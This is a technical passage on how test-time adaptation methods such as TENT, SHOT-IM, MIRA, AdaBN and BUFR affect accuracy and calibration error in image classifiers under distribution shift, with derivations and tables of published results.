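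### How closely accuracy and ECE move together

Accuracy and ECE usually get worse together as a corruption becomes stronger. Networks under shift are mostly overconfident, so their ECE rises by roughly the fall in accuracy minus the fall in confidence. In the satellite-image tests of *Beyond Accuracy*, simulated cloud of medium severity cut the average accuracy of 16 models from 84% to 34%, and ECE rose above 20% for all but one. Motion blur of the same severity left average accuracy at 66%, and ECE stayed below 20% for most of the models.

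Shifts that reduce accuracy by the same amount can still produce different calibration errors. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained models to recognise broad categories from some of their subtypes and tested them on others. For example, a model might learn "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars and then be tested on ships. A ship is a vehicle in both settings, so this is a covariate shift, but the image looks normal and only the kind of object is new.

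The comparison used images of the familiar subtypes, corrupted with effects such as blur and noise just enough to cause the same loss of accuracy as new subtypes. Averaged over four datasets, corruption lowered a standard network's confidence by 17.3 points, while clear images of new subtypes lowered it by only 9.9. On the largest dataset, with 25 categories, accuracy fell by about 30 points in both cases, so overconfidence grew by about 12 points under corruption and 19 under new subtypes.

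Models with similar accuracy under the same shift can also differ widely in calibration. On the new subtypes in that dataset, AlexNet, from 2012, was 51.3% accurate with an ECE of 21.4%, while a more recent vision transformer was 50.1% accurate with an ECE of 33.8%. The training method affects calibration too. Roschewitz and colleagues found that on two of their eight tasks, a method that discourages extreme probabilities gave half the ECE of ordinary training under shift, with similar accuracy. However, better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on the source.

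Most of these shifts reduce accuracy, so they don't reproduce the case where accuracy holds exactly and calibration fails. They do show that accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* tested this by ranking its 16 models on clean images and again under medium cloud, then comparing the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.39 between the two accuracy rankings and 0.07 between the two ECE rankings. The clean accuracy ranking predicted the ECE ranking under cloud somewhat better than the clean ECE ranking did, with a tau of 0.27. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 16 models. Under heavy sensor noise, the accuracy rankings didn't carry over either.

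The satellite tests also compared models that had learned their features from satellite and aerial images with models that had learned theirs from everyday photographs. On clean images, the two groups had almost the same accuracy and an ECE of 3% to 4%. Under corruption, their accuracies stayed close on average, but at medium cloud the satellite group's ECE was 40.0%, compared with 24.1% for the other group. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images left the satellite group's ECE at 40.3%, because these models were already well calibrated on clean images and needed little correction there.

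A possible reason is that the satellite models' features changed less when the images were cloudy, noisy or blurred, much like the feature lengths that Tian and colleagues measured. The classifier's confidence may therefore have fallen less, even though the features had lost just as much useful information. Stable features don't reliably predict overconfidence in a single model, because one satellite model, Panopticon, had equally stable features and was the least overconfident of all.

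## When does adapting by entropy minimisation make a model overconfident?

Under a shift, a model's accuracy usually falls further than its confidence, so the model is often overconfident even before adaptation. Entropy minimisation deliberately raises its confidence, in the hope that accuracy will rise too. ECE falls if accuracy rises by more than confidence does, and grows if it rises by less. Experiments have produced both outcomes, sometimes with the same method.

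### What the entropy loss does to a prediction

Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are. For one input it is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k. Entropy is highest when all the classes are equally likely and zero when one of them has a probability of 1. The formula contains no label, so a developer can compute it on unlabelled target images and train the network to reduce it.

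Take the two classes "tumour" and "no tumour". Let z be the raw score for tumour minus the raw score for no tumour, so that the probability of tumour is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The gradient of the entropy is then

dH/dz = −z × p × (1 − p)

Training moves z against the gradient, so z changes by an amount proportional to z × p × (1 − p). The change is positive when tumour is ahead and negative when it is behind, so the leading class always gains probability, whether or not it is correct.

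Suppose a model gives ten patches a tumour probability of 0.7 and seven of them contain tumour, so the model is calibrated on these patches. With a step size of 1, training with labels would push the logit z up by 0.3 for each of the seven and down by 0.7 for each of the other three, and these pushes cancel out. The entropy loss pushes z up by 0.18 for all ten. Labelled training therefore stops at the calibrated probability, while entropy minimisation keeps pushing the probability towards 1.

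A real network can't move each score separately, because all images share the same weights. The method can improve accuracy through these shared weights. If most confident predictions are right, an update that sharpens them may also change some wrong predictions to the right class. Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, trace the method to the observation that models tend to be more accurate where they are more confident. When many confident predictions are wrong, the same update can spread their errors to other images.

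### Pseudo-labelling, TENT and SHOT

**Pseudo-labelling** treats the model's own predicted class as the true label and trains on it in the usual way. Its loss for one input is −ln p(ŷ), where ŷ is the predicted class. In the two-class case, this pushes the leading score up by 1 minus the confidence:

| Confidence | Push from the entropy loss | Push from a pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
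| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Pseudo-labels most strongly affect uncertain predictions, where the labels are most likely to be wrong. Entropy minimisation has its strongest effect at a confidence of about 0.82. Both effects weaken as confidence approaches 1, but neither disappears before confidence reaches 1.

**TENT** minimises entropy at test time by updating only a small part of the network, the scale and shift that each normalisation layer applies to its signals. For each batch of target images, it normalises the network's internal signals with the batch's own means and variances, much as AdaBN does, then takes a step to reduce the average entropy of the predictions. The next batch goes through the updated network.

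TENT updates few weights, which limits the damage it can do but doesn't prevent overconfidence. Larger scales can lengthen the feature vector, which scales up all the raw scores in proportion and lowers entropy without correcting any predictions.

**SHOT** updates much more of the network. It freezes the last layer, which turns features into class scores, and trains the rest on the target images, usually over many passes. The core of its loss has two terms:

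L = (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) − H(p̄)

Here pᵢ is the prediction for image i, and p̄ is the average prediction over all n images. The entropy term makes individual predictions confident, and the diversity term, −H(p̄), spreads the average prediction across the classes.

Without the diversity term, a network could reach the lowest possible loss by predicting "tumour" for every patch with full confidence. With the term, that solution has a loss of 0, while a fully confident, even split between tumour and no tumour has a loss of −0.69. The term therefore discourages collapse into one class, but not overconfidence, because every prediction in the even split still has a confidence of 1. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct, since swapping the two classes throughout would leave it unchanged. The diversity term also favours predicting both classes equally often, which could bias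 the predictions at a hospital where only 5% of patches contain tumour.

The full method adds a form of pseudo-labelling and changes how the source model is trained, for example with label smoothing, which sets the training targets slightly below 1. Eastwood and colleagues tested the two-term loss by itself, under the name SHOT-IM, on photographs.

TENT, which has no diversity term, is at risk of collapse. Zhang and colleagues ran it on heavy-snow images from ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet. Accuracy rose briefly and then fell until the model gave nearly all its probability to one class. Excluding the images with the highest entropy didn't solve the problem.

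### Why ECE approaches the error rate

If a model's confidence is always at least 1 − ε, its ECE is within ε of its error rate. Replacing the mean confidence in each bin with 1 changes the gap between confidence and accuracy by at most ε. Each gap then equals the bin's error rate, and the average of these, weighted by bin size, is the model's error rate. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always at least 98% confident has an ECE within two points of 40%.

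Eastwood and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C come close to this limit. These datasets apply 19 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images. Eastwood and colleagues adapted an 18-layer network, trained on clean images, to each corruption separately. They used 150 passes over the unlabelled images for every method below that trains on them.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C error | CIFAR-100-C ECE |
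|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.2% | 28.2% | 63.6% | 19.4% |
| AdaBN | 19.6% | 11.2% | 43.4% | 12.5% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 17.5% | 17.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| SHOT-IM | 14.6% | 14.6% | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| TENT | 13.4% | 12.8% | 34.0% | 25.7% |

For pseudo-labelling and SHOT-IM, ECE was almost identical to the error rate, so nearly every prediction must have had a confidence close to 1. TENT's ECE was close to its error rate on CIFAR-10-C but noticeably below it on CIFAR-100-C.

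By this rule, a model that becomes almost certain of every prediction has a lower ECE than before only if its final error rate is below its original ECE. On CIFAR-10-C this required an accuracy above 71.8%, which all three methods reached. On CIFAR-100-C it required an accuracy above 80.6%, but the network's accuracy was only 76.4% even on clean images. Adaptation that pushed every confidence to 1 would therefore almost certainly make calibration worse on CIFAR-100-C.

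The individual corruptions follow the same pattern. On CIFAR-100-C, TENT raised accuracy for all 19 but lowered ECE only for the six with the highest ECE before adaptation. Under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, accuracy rose from 7.2% to 56.3% and ECE fell slightly, from 35.1% to 33.7%. Under a change of brightness, where the model was much better calibrated before adaptation, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 72.2%, but ECE more than tripled, from 6.3% to 20.7%.

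Comparing TENT with the unadapted model also makes the entropy loss look better for calibration than it is, because TENT replaces the normalisation statistics as well. AdaBN only replaces the statistics, and it had a lower ECE than TENT on both datasets. On CIFAR-10-C, the whole improvement in ECE therefore came from replacing the statistics, while 150 passes of entropy minimisation raised ECE slightly and increased accuracy by six points.

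Adaptation can raise accuracy without making a model this overconfident. Eastwood and colleagues' feature alignment method, Feature Restoration, reached 65.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 66.0% for TENT. Its ECE was 15.7%, ten points lower than TENT's.

### The same method with opposite results

In *MIRA*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran TENT on ImageNet-C with a 34-layer network that saw each image once, and ECE fell sharply. Both experiments measured ECE with ten equal-width bins and started from about 19%.

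| | 150 passes on CIFAR-100-C | One pass on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 36.4% → 66.0% | 18.4% → 34.2% |
| Mean confidence | about 56% → about 92% | 37.4% → 40.5% |
| ECE | 19.4% → 25.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% |

The mean confidences for CIFAR-100-C are estimates, obtained by adding ECE to accuracy, which assumes that the network was overconfident in every bin. Accuracy rose by 30 points and, on that assumption, confidence rose by about 36. On ImageNet-C, accuracy rose by 16 points and confidence by only 3. The model was still wrong about two-thirds of the time, but its confidence was well below 1, so its ECE was far below its error rate.

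Entropy minimisation had greatly improved calibration in this setting, but when Kim and colleagues then doubled the entropy loss, ECE rose from 6.4% to 7.3%. Accuracy rose further, from 34.2% to 36.6%, but mean confidence rose more, to 43.9%.

The two experiments clearly differ in the number of updates. Making 150 passes over 10,000 images in batches of 256 takes roughly 6,000 updates. Kim and colleagues' main tests made a single pass over 10,000 images in batches of 64, or about 157 updates. Eastwood and colleagues also ran TENT for one pass on CIFAR-100-C with the same network, which allows a more direct comparison. After that pass, accuracy was 63.1% and ECE was 14.3%. The other 149 passes raised accuracy by about 3 points and ECE by about 11 points.

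The comparison is imperfect because the one-pass figures are averages over the batches as they arrived, which include predictions from before the network had fully adapted. Eastwood and colleagues also chose the learning rate separately for the two cases. However, small batches tend to inflate measured ECE, so the true gap between one pass and 150 may be wider than the measured one.

A test by Kim and colleagues is consistent with this. They made images arrive at a fixed rate, so TENT had to skip some updates to keep up. With a 50-layer network on ImageNet-C, limiting the time lowered accuracy from 42.7% to 39.0% and ECE from 9.4% to 5.7%. The same happened on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where ECE fell from 16.5% to 13.3%. These results come from single runs, but each comparison used the same data and network.

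One pass of TENT also worked well on CIFAR-100-C in Kim and colleagues' tests, so the dataset alone doesn't explain the difference. They used ResNeXt, a different network whose training included altered images. ECE fell from 21.1% to 6.9%, and accuracy rose from 53.6% to 67.8%. In Eastwood and colleagues' one-pass test, ECE fell much less, to 14.3%. The choice of network, its original training and the learning rate could each have contributed to the difference.

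Networks also respond differently to the same images. On ImageNet-C snow, TENT reduced ECE from about 23% to 4.0% for a 50-layer residual network, but only to 11.2% for VGG-19, an older design. On fog, a 34-layer network stayed overconfident throughout the pass, while EfficientNet-B0, a small network, stayed underconfident. Making an underconfident model more confident can improve its calibration even if its accuracy stays the same.

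A single pass is not always safe either. Kim and colleagues applied TENT to CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to written descriptions, with one update per batch and a learning rate ten times the usual one. On CIFAR-10-C, the adapted model was 52.7% accurate with a mean confidence of 94.4%, and its ECE was 41.7%, close to the error rate of 47.3%. The comparison did not include an unadapted model, so it is unclear how much of the overconfidence came from TENT.

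The evidence is consistent with early updates producing most of the accuracy gain and later or larger updates mainly adding confidence. But no experiment here varied the number of updates, the learning rate, the network and the dataset one at a time, so a developer can't assume that the number of passes that was safe for one model will be safe for another.

### Adding noise to the last layer

Kim and colleagues' own method, MIRA, is designed to stop fragile predictions from driving the adaptation. It checks whether a prediction survives small random changes to the last layer. For each batch, it works as follows:

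1. The network computes the features of every image once.
2. MIRA makes 300 copies of the last layer and adds random noise to the weights of each. It tries 16 noise levels and picks the smallest that makes the copies disagree noticeably, preferably while they still mostly choose the same class.
3. It gives each image a weight, which is larger when the copies agree and when their average prediction is confident.
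4. It updates the normalisation layers to reduce two entropies, the entropy of the copies' average prediction and the average entropy of their separate predictions.

Disagreement is the entropy of the copies' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. Suppose two copies give tumour probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so the disagreement is 0.37. If both copies had given 0.5, the disagreement would be zero. Disagreement therefore distinguishes images that are consistently ambiguous to the model from those where its confidence depends on the exact weights.

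The next table shows how the parts of the method performed on ImageNet-C with the 34-layer network. NLL is the negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

| What the update reduces | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy (TENT) | 34.2% | 40.5% | 6.4% | 3.46 |
| Ordinary entropy, doubled | 36.6% | 43.9% | 7.3% | 3.29 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 34.1% | 36.6% | 4.1% | 3.45 |
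| Disagreement alone | 29.8% | 30.9% | 3.7% | 3.82 |
| Both entropies, all images equal | 36.4% | 39.6% | 4.4% | 3.28 |
| Both entropies, images weighted (full MIRA) | 37.0% | 39.9% | 4.4% | 3.24 |

Reducing disagreement alone gave the lowest ECE, but it was one of the least accurate methods, more than four points below TENT, and its NLL was also worse than TENT's. A likely reason is that copies which all give the same vague prediction have no disagreement, so this loss doesn't push the model to settle on a class.

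Most of MIRA's benefit comes from the noisy copies. Reducing the entropy of their average prediction gave the same accuracy as TENT with about four points less confidence. Weighting the images, which is meant to hold back fragile predictions, added 0.6 points of accuracy and left ECE unchanged.

MIRA can also be added to other adaptation methods. Kim and colleagues tried it with four of them on two datasets, and ECE fell in all eight cases, though by widely varying amounts. On ImageNet-C, ECE fell from 7.6% to 3.8% for one method but only from 5.5% to 5.3% for another.

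The method has settings that affect calibration more than accuracy. The most important is the threshold for how much disagreement the noise must cause. Raising it from the default lowered ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 4.5% to 3.0%, but raised ECE on ImageNet-C from 3.6% to 7.9%, above TENT's 4.8%. Without target labels, a user couldn't tell whether the change had improved or worsened calibration. The check that the copies still choose the same class had little effect on ImageNet-C. At the default setting, no batch there met both conditions, and the disagreement threshold alone decided the noise level.

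MIRA can't fix a model that has already failed. On a stream of related images with changing corruptions, TENT collapsed, with an accuracy of 14.8% and an ECE of 82.0%. Adding MIRA improved these only to 15.2% and 81.3%.

### Measuring confidence in another way

In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that TENT's calibration error tripled as it adapted to noisy CIFAR-10-C images. Their method, SICL, leaves the adaptation method unchanged and replaces the confidence it produces. SICL assumes that changes in an image's style, such as its colours or contrast, shouldn't change the answer.

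SICL takes the output of the network's first layer and treats the mean and spread of each channel as the image's style. It adds random noise to these values to create 20 versions of the image, then passes each through the rest of the network. Its first estimate of confidence is the share of versions that receive the original answer, so 18 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.9.

That estimate would fail for a collapsed model, which gives the same answer for every image. SICL therefore also makes versions of the image that keep the style but distort the content, and multiplies the estimate by the share of these that change the answer. If the estimate is 0.9 and 18 of 20 distorted versions change the answer, the final confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If none do, the confidence is zero. The method needs no labels, source data or further training, but it needs extra passes through the network for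 every image.

When TENT adapted a 50-layer network to one corruption at a time, the network's ECE with SICL was 6.4% on CIFAR-10-C, 7.5% on CIFAR-100-C and 10.0% on ImageNet-C. Nam and colleagues compared SICL with four other ways of correcting confidence, using five adaptation methods and three networks, and report that ECE was on average 13 percentage points lower with SICL.

That average overstates SICL's advantage because one of the four alternatives did very badly, with an average ECE of 45% on CIFAR-10-C. SICL still beat the best alternative for each dataset and type of stream, by between 2.5 and 8.3 points on average. The main comparison doesn't include the adapted models' own confidence, so it doesn't show how much SICL improves on uncorrected TENT.

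### Changing what the loss rewards

COME, the method of Zhang and colleagues, gives the model a way to lower its entropy without choosing a class. It adds an "I don't know" option, whose share is

u = K / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where K is the number of classes and zₖ is the raw score for class k. With two classes, exponentials of 3 and 1.5 give a confidence of 0.67 and an "I don't know" share of 0.44. Exponentials of 30 and 15 give the same confidence but a share of only 0.04. Softmax can't distinguish between these cases, because it uses only the ratio of the exponentials.

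COME minimises the entropy over the classes and this extra option together. It also treats the overall size of the raw scores as fixed when computing each update, so minimising the entropy no longer directly pushes them all to be larger. The main improvements it reports are up to 34.5% in accuracy and 15.1% in false positive rate, neither of which measures calibration as ECE does.

Another approach is to select which predictions become more confident. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024) began with EATA, which leaves high-entropy and repetitive images out of the updates. They had found that training on more high-entropy images made the adapted model less accurate. But EATA still applies the ordinary entropy loss to the remaining images, and in Kim and colleagues' tests its ECE was lower than TENT's on CIFAR-100-C (5.6%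 against 6.9%) and higher on ImageNet-C (5.5% against 4.8%).

Tan and colleagues therefore changed the loss as well. Their revised method, EATA-C, trains the full network and a smaller network, made by randomly leaving parts out, to agree in their predictions. It also lowers the entropy of the prediction when the two networks choose the same class and raises it when they don't. Tan and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than with EATA. However, the two networks can agree on the wrong class, and EATA-C will then make the model more confident in that mistake.

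## Does aligning features with the source keep a model calibrated on corrupted digits?

Feature alignment matches a network's internal features on the target data to those on the source, so the later layers receive the kind of input they were trained on. It contains no term that rewards confidence. On shifted characters, the strongest alignment method had an average ECE of about 5%, compared with about 30% for entropy minimisation. However, alignment tends to move confidence back towards its source level whether or not accuracy recovers, so good calibration also depends on recovering accuracy.

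### Replacing the normalisation statistics

AdaBN, the simplest of these methods, works on batch normalisation layers, which put each internal signal on a standard scale. *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016), which introduced it, writes the operation in two steps:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

y = γx̂ + β

Here x is the incoming signal, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x in the current batch. After training, the layer normally uses stored values from the training set. AdaBN replaces those values with the mean and standard deviation of the target data and keeps all the learned weights. According to *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), the method assumes that knowledge about the task is stored in the weights and knowledge about the domain in the statistics.

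In the toy example from the first section, the new instrument adds 2 to every reading, so the target mean is 2 rather than 0. Subtracting that mean makes the old rule work again.

This depends on the classes being equally common. If 90% of the target objects were positive, the target mean would be 2.8 rather than 2. Positive readings run from 2.5 to 3.5, so 30% of them would fall below the new mean, and the model would classify them as negative. AdaBN subtracts the target mean whether it moved because the instrument changed or because the mix of objects did.

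Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, studied why new statistics might also improve calibration. Their method recomputes μ and σ for each batch of test images. They found that corrupted images push a network's signals outside the range seen in training, where its confidence may be unreliable, and that the new statistics bring the signals back into range. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the re-normalised network was slightly less confident than before and more often right at a given confidence. They also compared σ to a temperature, because dividing by a larger σ shrinks the signals. The method sets σ without labels.

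In Nado and colleagues' tests, ECE and accuracy didn't always improve together. On ImageNet-v2, a newer set of ordinary photographs, the new statistics lowered a 50-layer network's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% and its ECE from 8.5% to 6.5%. For an ensemble, ECE rose from 2.0% to 2.6%. The new statistics also did worse than the stored ones on corrupted images when the network had first been trained on 300 million other images. They suspect that the stored statistics already reflected many images like the corrupted ones.

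### What the mean and variance leave out

Two distributions can have the same mean and variance but different shapes. Suppose a signal takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on four source images, and a shift squares each value:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source signal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Signal after the shift | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| After matching the mean and variance | 0.38 | 0.70 | 1.66 | 3.26 |
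| After matching percentiles | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Matching the mean and variance can only shift and rescale the values, so it can't undo the squaring. Matching percentiles maps the lowest target value to the lowest source value, and so on in order, which recovers the original signal.

Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025) prove in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* that, for a network with one hidden layer, matching percentiles completely removes a shift's distortion if the shift distorts each signal separately and preserves the order of its values. Matching the mean and variance does so only if the distortion is linear.

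The percentile method stores the percentiles of each signal on 10,000 training images and maps the target percentiles onto them, without retraining the network. On moderately corrupted ImageNet photographs, a 50-layer network was 41.6% accurate without adaptation, 53.1% with new means and variances, and 54.4% with matched percentiles. Most of the gain therefore came from the mean and variance. The percentile method also works in networks without batch normalisation, where AdaBN has nothing to replace. The reported gains are in accuracy, so they don't show whether matching the full shape of each signal's distribution also improves calibration.

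### Restoring features with histograms

Feature Restoration, the method of Eastwood and colleagues, also matches the shape of each distribution, but it does so by retraining the network. It has four steps:

1. The developer trains the network on labelled source data in the usual way.
2. The developer passes the source data through the network again and stores a histogram, with eight bins, for every feature and every raw score. The features are the inputs to the last layer.
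3. At the new site, the method computes the same histograms for each batch of unlabelled target images.
4. It then updates the layers that produce the features, so that the target histograms move closer to the stored ones. The last layer stays fixed, as in SHOT.

The loss adds up the difference between the source and target histograms over all features and raw scores. For one histogram, with a share pᵦ of source images and qᵦ of target images in bin b, the difference is

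D = ½ Σᵦ pᵦ ln(pᵦ / qᵦ) + ½ Σᵦ qᵦ ln(qᵦ / pᵦ)

This is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two histograms are identical. Suppose a feature detects a horizontal stroke and is "on" for 25% of source images but 50% of target images. With one bin for "on" and one for "off", D is about 0.14. Training lowers D by changing the earlier layers so that the feature turns on less often.

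Feature Restoration uses histograms with soft bins, where a value near the edge of a bin counts partly towards the next one, so small changes in the network change the histogram smoothly. An ordinary histogram wouldn't work as a training loss, because its counts don't change when a value moves slightly within a bin.

Histograms suit this task because real features often have distributions that are lopsided or have two peaks. In the network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the two peaks correspond roughly to "detected" and "not detected". Under impulse noise, many of these distributions had a single peak but a similar mean, so comparing means would miss the change.

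Including the raw scores in the loss limits how the features can match. It also matters for confidence, which comes directly from those scores. When Eastwood and colleagues left the raw scores out, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 62.3% on CIFAR-100-C, but by only half a point on the easier CIFAR-10-C.

### Starting with the early layers

Updating every layer at once can damage parts of the network that were working. If an image becomes blurrier or changes colour, the first layers may no longer detect edges properly, but the later layers can still combine edges into letters. Eastwood and colleagues therefore developed BUFR, a bottom-up version that trains the first block of layers for 30 passes over the target data while the others stay fixed, then frees the next block, and so on. The learning rate falls as more blocks become free, which further protects the later layers.

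The idea was tested by examining filters inside the network. One first-layer filter detected horizontal edges in white characters on black. When the characters were pink on green, it still responded to patterns of light and dark, but these no longer marked horizontal edges. Aligning the filter's outputs with the stored histogram made it respond to edges again.

A second check used "crystals", a shift that gives the character and its background new colours and textures. Before adaptation, the signals in every layer were distributed very differently from those on the source. Updating only the first layer largely restored the source distributions in all the later layers, so most of the mismatch in those layers had come from the first.

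Updating the first two blocks was also enough for several other shifts. Ordinary Feature Restoration changed the weights in all layers by similar amounts, while BUFR mainly changed those in the early layers.

### Results on digits and characters

Eastwood and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST-C and EMNIST-DA with a small five-layer network. They trained it on clean characters and adapted it to each shift separately, using all the unlabelled target images, which for EMNIST-DA were 400 in each of 47 classes. The methods that train the network, apart from BUFR, made 150 passes over these images. The results below are averages over five random seeds, and the ECE is computed with ten equal-width bins. SHOT-IM is the version of SHOT that makes individual predictions confident while spreading them across the classes.

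Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE:

| Method | MNIST-C | EMNIST-DA, all 13 shifts | EMNIST-DA, mild shift | EMNIST-DA, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 86.2%, 7.2% | 29.5%, 30.8% | 78.5%, 4.8% | 3.8%, 42.6% |
| AdaBN | 94.2%, 4.1% | 46.2%, 30.3% | 84.9%, 4.9% | 3.7%, 52.4% |
| SHOT-IM | 97.3%, 2.3% | 70.3%, 29.6% | 86.3%, 13.7% | 24.0%, 76.0% |
| BUFR | 96.4%, 3.0% | 86.1%, 4.7% | 87.0%, 4.2% | 84.6%, 5.6% |

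The mild shift is shot noise, a grainy speckle, and the severe one is "sky", which changes the colours of the character and its background. AdaBN was most accurate on shot noise and least accurate on sky. On clean characters, the network was 89.4% accurate with an ECE of 2.3%, so BUFR recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shifts.

The mild shift gives the clearest comparison of calibration because SHOT-IM and BUFR ended with nearly the same accuracy, 86.3% and 87.0%. SHOT-IM's ECE was more than three times as high as BUFR's. Compared with the unadapted network, BUFR improved both accuracy and ECE, whereas SHOT-IM raised accuracy by almost eight points but also raised ECE by almost nine.

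These figures fit the rule from the last section that ECE approaches the error rate when a model is almost certain of every answer:

| Test | SHOT-IM error | SHOT-IM ECE | BUFR error | BUFR ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-C | 2.7% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| EMNIST-DA, all shifts | 29.7% | 29.6% | 13.9% | 4.7% |
| EMNIST-DA, mild shift | 13.7% | 13.7% | 13.0% | 4.2% |
| EMNIST-DA, severe shift | 76.0% | 76.0% | 15.4% | 5.6% |

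On all three EMNIST-DA measures, SHOT-IM's ECE is within 0.1 points of its error rate. BUFR's ECE is about a third of its error rate on these measures, which means that it made many of its mistakes with lower confidence. On MNIST-C, both methods have an ECE close to their error rate, but they make so few mistakes on digits that extreme confidence adds little calibration error.

SHOT-IM's accuracy also varied more between runs. On "grass", another background shift, it averaged 42.4% with a standard deviation of 41 points, so some runs classified most of the characters correctly while others got almost none right. BUFR reached 84.5% on the same shift, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

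BUFR had a lower average ECE than a network trained on labelled target characters, which had an ECE of 7.3% and an accuracy of 86.8%. This second network was tested on only a tenth of the target images, which inflates ECE a little. Training on labels can also make a network overconfident, so BUFR's lower ECE doesn't mean that unlabelled data is more useful than labels.

### Why AdaBN left ECE at 30%

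AdaBN raised accuracy on EMNIST-DA by almost 17 points, but its average ECE barely changed because ECE fell on some shifts and rose on others. On the eight shifts that don't replace the background, such as fog and noise, accuracy rose from 40.9% to 62.8% and ECE fell from 28.9% to 20.3%. On the five that replace the background, accuracy rose from about 11% to 20%, but ECE also rose, from about 34% to 46%.

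The grass shift is the most extreme case. Accuracy rose only from 2.3% to 6.1%, barely above guessing among 47 classes, while ECE rose from 21.6% to 61.3%. With so few correct answers, an ECE this large must come almost entirely from overconfidence. Mean confidence was at most 24% before AdaBN and at least 55% after it. AdaBN's new statistics probably returned the signals to their usual size, which made the raw scores large again, but did not restore what the signals meant.

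Better alignment generally gave better calibration. Eastwood and colleagues also tested two methods that retrain the network to match simpler summaries of its features. One matches the mean and variance of each feature, and the other also matches the correlations between features. To see how well each method restored the features, they compared the network's features for a clean character with those for a shifted copy of the same character:

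| Method | Distance from clean features | EMNIST-DA accuracy | EMNIST-DA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 3.2 | 29.5% | 30.8% |
| AdaBN | 3.1 | 46.2% | 30.3% |
| Training to match means and variances | 2.9 | 51.8% | 26.7% |
| Training to match correlations too | 2.0 | 67.9% | 17.4% |
| Feature Restoration | 1.8 | 74.4% | 12.9% |
| BUFR | 1.2 | 86.1% | 4.7% |

Among these six, methods with a smaller distance always had a lower ECE. This pattern did not hold for methods that reward confidence. Pseudo-labelling, which trains the network on its own predictions, had a distance of 2.6, smaller than AdaBN's, but its ECE was 49.9%. Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between distance and ECE was 0.6, which is fairly weak evidence from so few methods.

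### Confidence returns to its source level

Feature Restoration matches the raw scores as well as the features, so it should bring confidence back to roughly what it was on clean data. The published results support this. Mean confidence can't be higher than accuracy plus ECE, which gives an upper limit for each test:

| Benchmark | Accuracy on clean data | BUFR accuracy | Confidence limit on clean data | BUFR confidence limit | BUFR ECE |
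|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-C | 99.5% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 3.0% |
| EMNIST-DA | 89.4% | 86.1% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 95.3% | 89.4% | 97.7% | 99.4% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 76.4% | 68.5% | 81.2% | 83.0% | 14.5% |

The limits after adaptation are within two points of those on clean data. If actual confidence also returned to its old level, any accuracy that BUFR did not recover would become overconfidence. ECE was indeed higher on the photographs, where accuracy after BUFR remained further below its level on clean data.

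On CIFAR-10-C, BUFR's ECE of 10.0% was almost as high as its error rate of 10.6%. A method without an entropy term can therefore still make wrong predictions with near-total confidence if its source model was already very confident. The character network was less confident on clean data, which partly explains why BUFR looks so well calibrated on EMNIST-DA.

An alignment method that gives higher accuracy doesn't always give a lower ECE either. On CIFAR-100-C, AdaBN was 12 points less accurate than BUFR but had a lower ECE, 12.5% against 14.5%. AdaBN's predictions were also less confident, with a mean confidence of at most about 69%.

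Even on characters, alignment left the model poorly calibrated when it didn't recover the correct predictions. On the sky shift, ordinary Feature Restoration reached only 15.3% accuracy, and its ECE of 58.0% was higher than the unadapted network's 42.6%. Unfreezing the layers from the bottom up raised accuracy to 84.6% and lowered ECE to 5.6%, so on this shift the order of training mattered more than the alignment loss.

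### The corruption that reversed the order on MNIST-C

SHOT-IM had a lower average ECE than BUFR on MNIST-C, 2.3% against 3.0%. The difference comes entirely from one of the 15 corruptions, translation, which moves the digit away from the centre. On these digits, BUFR had an accuracy of 64.5% and an ECE of 33.7%, while SHOT-IM had an accuracy of 75.1% and an ECE of 24.2%. Without this corruption, both methods had an average ECE of 0.8% and an accuracy of almost 99%.

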